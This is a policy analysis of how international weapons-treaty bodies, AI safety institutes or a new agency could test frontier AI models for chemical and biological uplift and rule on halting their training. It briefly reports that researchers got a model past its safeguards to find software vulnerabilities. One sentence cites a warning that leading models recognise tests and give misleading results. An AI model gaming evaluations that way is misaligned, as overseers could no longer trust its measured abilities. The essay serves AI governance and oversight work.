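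Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, complained that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities. The company reported that several less capable models it tested, including one from a Chinese developer, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also trained a new filter that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Government testers examined both the old and new safeguards.

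Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the evidence as weak. But if its tests were right, the evidence that prompted the order showed no uplift over the alternatives, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to the model anyway. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

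A national order took effect within hours, and the government and the company resolved the matter in less than three weeks because they worked together. That speed is encouraging, but the grounds for lifting the halt are less so. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which no rival government would accept as a reason to end an international halt.

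In the invented case, the developer's own data imply about a 61% chance that the true chemical ratio is 2 or more. If governments imposed a provisional halt whenever they saw evidence like this, roughly four in ten halts would be mistaken. A mistaken halt would leave computers idle and, if competitors kept training, let them catch up. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023 by seven months on average, and by as little as four. If the host were the United States and the rival were China, a mistaken halt lasting the full 23 weeks would use up about three quarters of the average lead. The rival would therefore have a good reason to file even if it thought the claim was weak.

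The chemical convention has a mild deterrent against such tactics. After a challenge inspection, the Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right to request one, and if so considers whether that state should pay some of the costs. A government hoping to catch up with the leading developer might be willing to pay. A stronger rule would require a state requesting a provisional halt to stop comparable training on its own territory during the halt. This would not deter a government with no frontier developers, or one whose developer had just finished a training run, so the standing panel should also have to find the claim plausible before training stops.

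A provisional halt should also end on a fixed date. Eight weeks would fit the shortened procedure, with one extension if the host or the developer had delayed the tests. Without a time limit, the rival could keep the halt in place by prolonging the case, and in the slow version training would stop for two years without a ruling.

Governments could instead restrict access to the disputed model and let training continue. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at about the same time. A mistaken access restriction does less harm to the developer's competitiveness than a mistaken halt to training. But the developer could still train a more capable model while the case was heard, so restricting access suits a weak claim better than a strong one.

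### Where the case could fail

| Failure point | How it would show | More exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Members deny that the case belongs there | Debate about scope takes up the first meetings, and no experts start work | Geneva, where one objection is enough |
| The host refuses access to the model | The experts' report cites only published documents | Geneva, which has no testers or tested rules for keeping a developer's secrets |
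| Experts are hard to find | Months pass between the request and the first test | Geneva, though The Hague would also have to recruit |
| Money runs out | Staff postpone a trial or leave it half finished | The Hague, which would be paying for the tests |
| A government files to slow a competitor | The request arrives just before a major training run, with little evidence | The Hague, because it could act quickly enough to do damage |
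| Someone leaks the model or the test answers | Unpublished tasks or dangerous transcripts appear online | The Hague, which would hold more of this material |
| Advisers disagree | The report sets out several ratios and makes no finding | Geneva, because its experts need consensus |
| Governments vote by alliance | The votes resemble those on Syria, whatever the data | The Hague |
| One government blocks the decision | The meeting ends with a procedural report | Geneva |
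| The two institutions disagree about a toxin | One finds the trigger reached and the other does not | Both equally |
| The ruling comes too late | The developer has already trained a successor | Geneva, where a report alone takes eight to 20 months |
| The host ignores the ruling | Training continues after the deadline | The Hague, because Geneva would probably produce no ruling to ignore |

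## Dividing the work between these and other bodies

The invented case went badly partly because each institution had to do jobs outside its experience. Halt parties could instead give the testing, the advice and the ruling to different bodies, and use the weapons conventions only where they can help.

### What people have proposed

No published proposal seems to have the OPCW or the BWC's members rule on an AI model. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026), by a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, comes closest. It would require developers to submit their tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body that can assess them, and would create formal channels between developers and institutions such as the OPCW.

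Anthropic has advertised for a chemical weapons specialist, and OpenAI has reportedly sought someone similar. Sofi complains that these specialists do much the same work as treaty inspectors but answer to a company's board, while the OPCW has the expertise but cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its results. Mandatory disclosure would solve part of the evidence problem, but someone would still have to decide which results should stop training, and Sofi does not say who should.

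In Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, Onzila Aziz of a Pakistani think tank argues that the CWC should govern AI tools for designing and making chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves, because the risk is moving from materials and plants to algorithms and data. Aziz also warns that AI could produce new toxic chemicals faster than the OPCW's procedures can handle them, which is a reason to fix those procedures before giving the organisation another job.

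Groups that lobby the OPCW about AI have asked for less. In *Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Kiyaei and Roul (2025) spoke for a coalition of non-governmental organisations at the annual Conference. They asked for norms on acceptable uses of AI in chemical industries, and for funding and access for groups like their own.

Other writers treat the conventions as examples for a different body to follow. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the OPCW as a model for controlling computing power because chemical plants, like data centres, have both peaceful and dangerous uses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares the powers, governance and compliance failures of nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements to draw lessons for new AI institutions.

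Several proposals would place the judgement outside the conventions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends audits overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes, which could pause development. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, want a standing forum where developers and outside security experts jointly decide which abilities need limits. Their proposal follows a meeting of more than 100 experts at Asilomar, California, in April 2026. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, considers the BWC badly under-resourced and proposes that the United States and China work on shared norms for open models.

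Two more sources mention existing treaties without giving them a specific role in judging models. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 that builds on "existing global frameworks". That deadline is less than four weeks away. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) regards calls for a new agreement as disconnected from reality and would instead ask what needs to be added to agreements such as the BWC.

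The lack of a fuller proposal probably has two causes. People who draft AI treaties mostly start from computation, which inspectors can count without a weapons expert, and people who work on the weapons conventions know how hard it is to add to them.

### Comparing the candidates

The table shows what each candidate could bring to an uplift case in late 2026.

| Candidate | Mandate | Access to models | Weapons expertise | Acceptance by rival states |
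|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Can advise on chemistry; cannot rule on models | None by right | Strong on chemical weapons | China and the United States both supported its AI study; Russia rejects its attribution work |
| BWC science mechanism | Advisory, if states create it | None in the draft | Could draw on biologists from all member states | All members could take part, and one could block it |
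| National AI institutes and their network | Set by each government | Often good, but usually depends on the developer's agreement | Varies, and often depends on help from other agencies | Poor between the United States and China |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assesses evidence; does not prescribe policy | None by right | Limited | Good on paper, with American, Chinese and Russian members |
| Outside auditors and embedded evaluators | Set by contract or national law | Potentially the fullest, often on the developer's terms | Good at a few specialist groups | Poor, unless both sides choose them |
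| New agency | Whatever its founders agree | Whatever its founders agree | It would have to recruit | Depends on whether the United States and China join |

The UN panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025, has the most useful membership for advice on AI in general. Its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), lists 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Two come from the United States, two from China, one from Russia and one from Israel, which belongs to neither weapons convention. The panel also plans short briefs during the year, so it could comment on trial methods sooner than the BWC's science mechanism. But weapons are a small part of its remit, which also covers schools, jobs and human rights.

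The International AI Safety Report involves fewer countries. According to IISD, a research institute that follows international policy, the panel advising the report's chair draws on 28 countries, including China but not the United States or Russia.

Neither group can replace weapons experts. Herzog and colleagues point out that developers may be the first to notice a new ability, but people who study weapons and conflict have to judge when it becomes a security risk. The SAB could make that judgment for chemistry. Its members would also need help explaining their answer to diplomats, especially if it included an interval such as 1.2 to 4.0. Speakers at UNIDIR's August event agreed that scientific advice has an effect only after someone has put it in terms diplomats can understand.

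National AI institutes are best placed to gather evidence because they employ specialists in testing models. The UN panel warns that leading models are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. An OPCW chemist would be unlikely to notice this. But even specialists struggle to test for biological uplift. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that tests lag behind what models can do, and that variable biological data and tacit knowledge make uplift hard to measure.

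Private auditors can add people and skills, but they are in a weak position, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. Their access varies between developers, who often choose what to test and are not required to act on the results. SecureBio does this kind of testing and would benefit from more of it, but its criticisms are fair.

An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, could follow a model's abilities during training. A conditional halt needs this access because a test just before release may come too late. Embedded evaluators may come to share the company's outlook, so the halt parties should choose and pay them, and move them between companies.

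Any tester would also need an agreed test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, unlike earlier versions, did not name in advance the tests that would show a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether a model had crossed even the lower of its two chemical and biological thresholds.

Institutes that are good at testing would make poor judges because rival countries would distrust their rulings. Few people in Beijing would be convinced if an American institute cleared an American model, and Washington would be just as suspicious of a Chinese institute. A network of institutes could share the responsibility, but the existing one began in 2024 without China. The UN panel could not rule without abandoning its mandate. The remaining options are the OPCW's Executive Council, which could rule only on chemical weapons,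 and a council of the parties to the halt. Whichever body rules, the host government would have to order the developer to stop training.

### The OPCW rules on chemical triggers

Under the simplest design, the halt agreement would name the OPCW as judge for chemical weapons only. Approved outside teams would test the model, the SAB would advise on the stand-in task, and the Executive Council would vote. In the hypothetical case, the Council would rule on the chemical result, but nobody would rule on the biological one.

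The OPCW already has the council, laboratory and confidentiality rules this would require. Members could discuss the idea at the CWC's Sixth Review Conference in 2028, which Britain has called an opportunity for "substantial reform" of verification, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero. Britain asked members to use the time before the conference to prepare for technological change, but it did not propose rulings on AI models.

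The design's obvious weakness is that it starts with chemical weapons, where the tests are poorer. A developer whose model fell below the chemical trigger could keep training it, no matter how much it helped people grow viruses. The design would therefore work better as a trial. For the first two years, the Council could issue non-binding findings, and governments would learn whether members voted on the evidence or by alliance before those votes could stop a training run.

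### AI institutes test, weapons experts certify the threat

A second design would separate measuring what a model can do from judging whether that ability is dangerous. The host's own institute, which can get access most easily, would test each model, and so would an institute that the host and its rivals both accept, perhaps Singapore's. Separate panels of chemical and biological weapons experts would certify which tasks are good stand-ins for weapons work and what success at them implies.

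SAB members could join the chemical panel as individuals. The biological panel could use advice from the BWC's science mechanism if it exists by then, and otherwise recruit from the UN Secretary-General's roster of experts.

These panels would settle questions that an AI tester cannot. Lewis, for example, argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI does not remove the difficulties of using them. If he is right, a trial of growing a virus tests a step that is not the main barrier. The Hong trial casts doubt on his claim that the weapons are easy to make, because hardly any novices finished even the harmless core tasks. But it did not test delivery, and judging how much that matters takes knowledge of weapons.

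The order of work affects how often the system makes mistakes. Suppose the institutes and the panel each judge a model correctly 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. If training stops only when both find that a model is above the trigger, they will catch about 72% of the models above it and wrongly halt about 2% of those below it. To avoid missing so many dangerous models, the panels should certify the tasks before any case begins. The institutes' result would then decide whether a model had reached the trigger, unless the panel found that the testers had departed from the certified method.

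The halt parties would still have to make that result binding. They could let it stand unless two thirds of the governments without a stake in the case voted to reject it. The institutes would still be vulnerable because they belong to governments, which could cut their budgets or change their priorities during a case.

### A new body covers both fields

Halt parties could instead set up an agency with its own council, technical staff and list of approved testing teams. It could copy the OPCW's two-thirds votes, its double laboratory checks and its rule that interested states cannot vote on stopping an inspection. It would have no reason to copy the OPCW Council's seats for states with large chemical industries or its treatment of abstentions.

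A single agency could test a toxin task from start to finish, which would avoid the split findings in the hypothetical toxin case. Only states that had accepted the halt would control the agency, so the other members of the two conventions could not block it.

The difficulty is that a new agency would start from nothing. States signed the CWC in 1993, but the OPCW did not begin work until 1997. A dozen governments might move faster, but their agency would have no record when it first ruled against a powerful country's company. Running costs would be a smaller problem. Two laboratory trials a year at the Hong trial's price would cost each of the 12 parties about $320,000 a year, before salaries and offices.

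All three designs require a halt agreement, national laws to carry it out, and hosts that let outsiders test models with the safeguards off. Their other requirements differ.

| What states must provide | OPCW rules on chemical triggers | Institutes test, weapons experts certify | New body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal step beyond the halt agreement | A Conference decision, by consensus or two thirds of the votes cast | None under either convention | A founding treaty, which could be the halt agreement itself |
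| Testers | Outside teams that the OPCW approves | The host's institute and a foreign one | The agency's staff and approved teams |
| Secret information about weapons | Shared under the OPCW's existing rules | Shared with two small panels | Shared under rules that nobody has tried |
| Money | The full cost in advance, kept apart from the OPCW's budget | Larger budgets for the institutes, and pay for the panels | Staff, offices and trials from the first day |
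| Biological weapons | A separate arrangement | Nothing further | Nothing further |

The second design requires the least from states outside the halt agreement, so it could probably start soonest. If it worked, its institutes and panels could later become part of a new agency.

### Whether to involve the weapons conventions at all

The first two designs draw on the conventions' experts or institutions, and there are good reasons to leave both alone. One is that they are already overstretched. While the OPCW was running short of money this autumn, Britain welcomed plans to return to 241 industry inspections and called for more work on Syria and on Russia's conduct in Ukraine. Britain also wanted Sudan to investigate alleged chemical attacks and share its findings with the OPCW. In Geneva, the BWC Working Group has to agree on seven subjects, and NTI notes that many delegations are small.

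Halt parties could pay for the extra work, which would solve much of the problem in The Hague. But funding could not get them more attention from diplomats in Geneva, which is a good reason to ask the BWC only for occasional advice.

AI would also get drawn into disputes that have little to do with it. According to NTI, BWC members disagree sharply about transfer controls. Some want easier access to biological materials, technology and expertise, and others want to keep the right to restrict them. An uplift ruling would restrict technology, so states would probably disagree over it in the same way. According to Lewis, China used to propose thresholds in conventional arms talks that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. A government could similarly favour uplift triggers based on tasks at which its own developers' models are weak.

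Supporters of the conventions can reply that rival states already accept them as a place to work together. China hosted one meeting of the OPCW's AI working group, and OPCW (2025) records that a speaker from CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, gave the group a presentation on China's AI development. In autumn 2026 the Executive Council unanimously supported a revised budget and a decision to strengthen the OPCW's capacity to analyse toxins. These are signs of goodwill, but Russia was not on the Council at the time, and none of the decisions threatened any state's leading company.

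Because membership of the conventions is nearly universal, almost every government could hear the evidence about a dangerous model, including those that might suffer an attack but will never train a frontier model themselves. But Lewis argues that every additional participant makes agreement harder, and considers the UN too diffuse a place to begin. The UN panel's report also finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so the extra members would add little judgement to the decisions they voted on. It would make more sense to let the halt parties decide and to send the other members the public part of each ruling.

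The conventions' handling of secrets is a better argument for using an existing body, though it applies only to the OPCW. A new agency could quickly copy the OPCW's confidentiality rules, but it would take years to build a similar record of inspecting plants in rival countries.

Using both conventions would mean that two forums assess the same model, and their findings could conflict. There is still a case for keeping the chemical and biological experts separate. In the newsletter article *Mind the Chemical Gap*, osint4cbrne criticises developers for using biological tests as a proxy for chemical risk, because the ingredients, supply chains and signs of production are different. A model could get much better at helping with one kind of weapon without getting better at helping with the other. Two expert panels could assess the two risks separately and report to one decision-maker, who would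 issue a single ruling.

The most serious objection is that an AI dispute could damage the conventions themselves. If the Executive Council ruled against an American company, the United States could withhold its contribution or leave the OPCW, and the search for chemical weapons in Syria would suffer. The danger would be much smaller if individual SAB members only helped to certify the tests, because the Council would never vote on the model.
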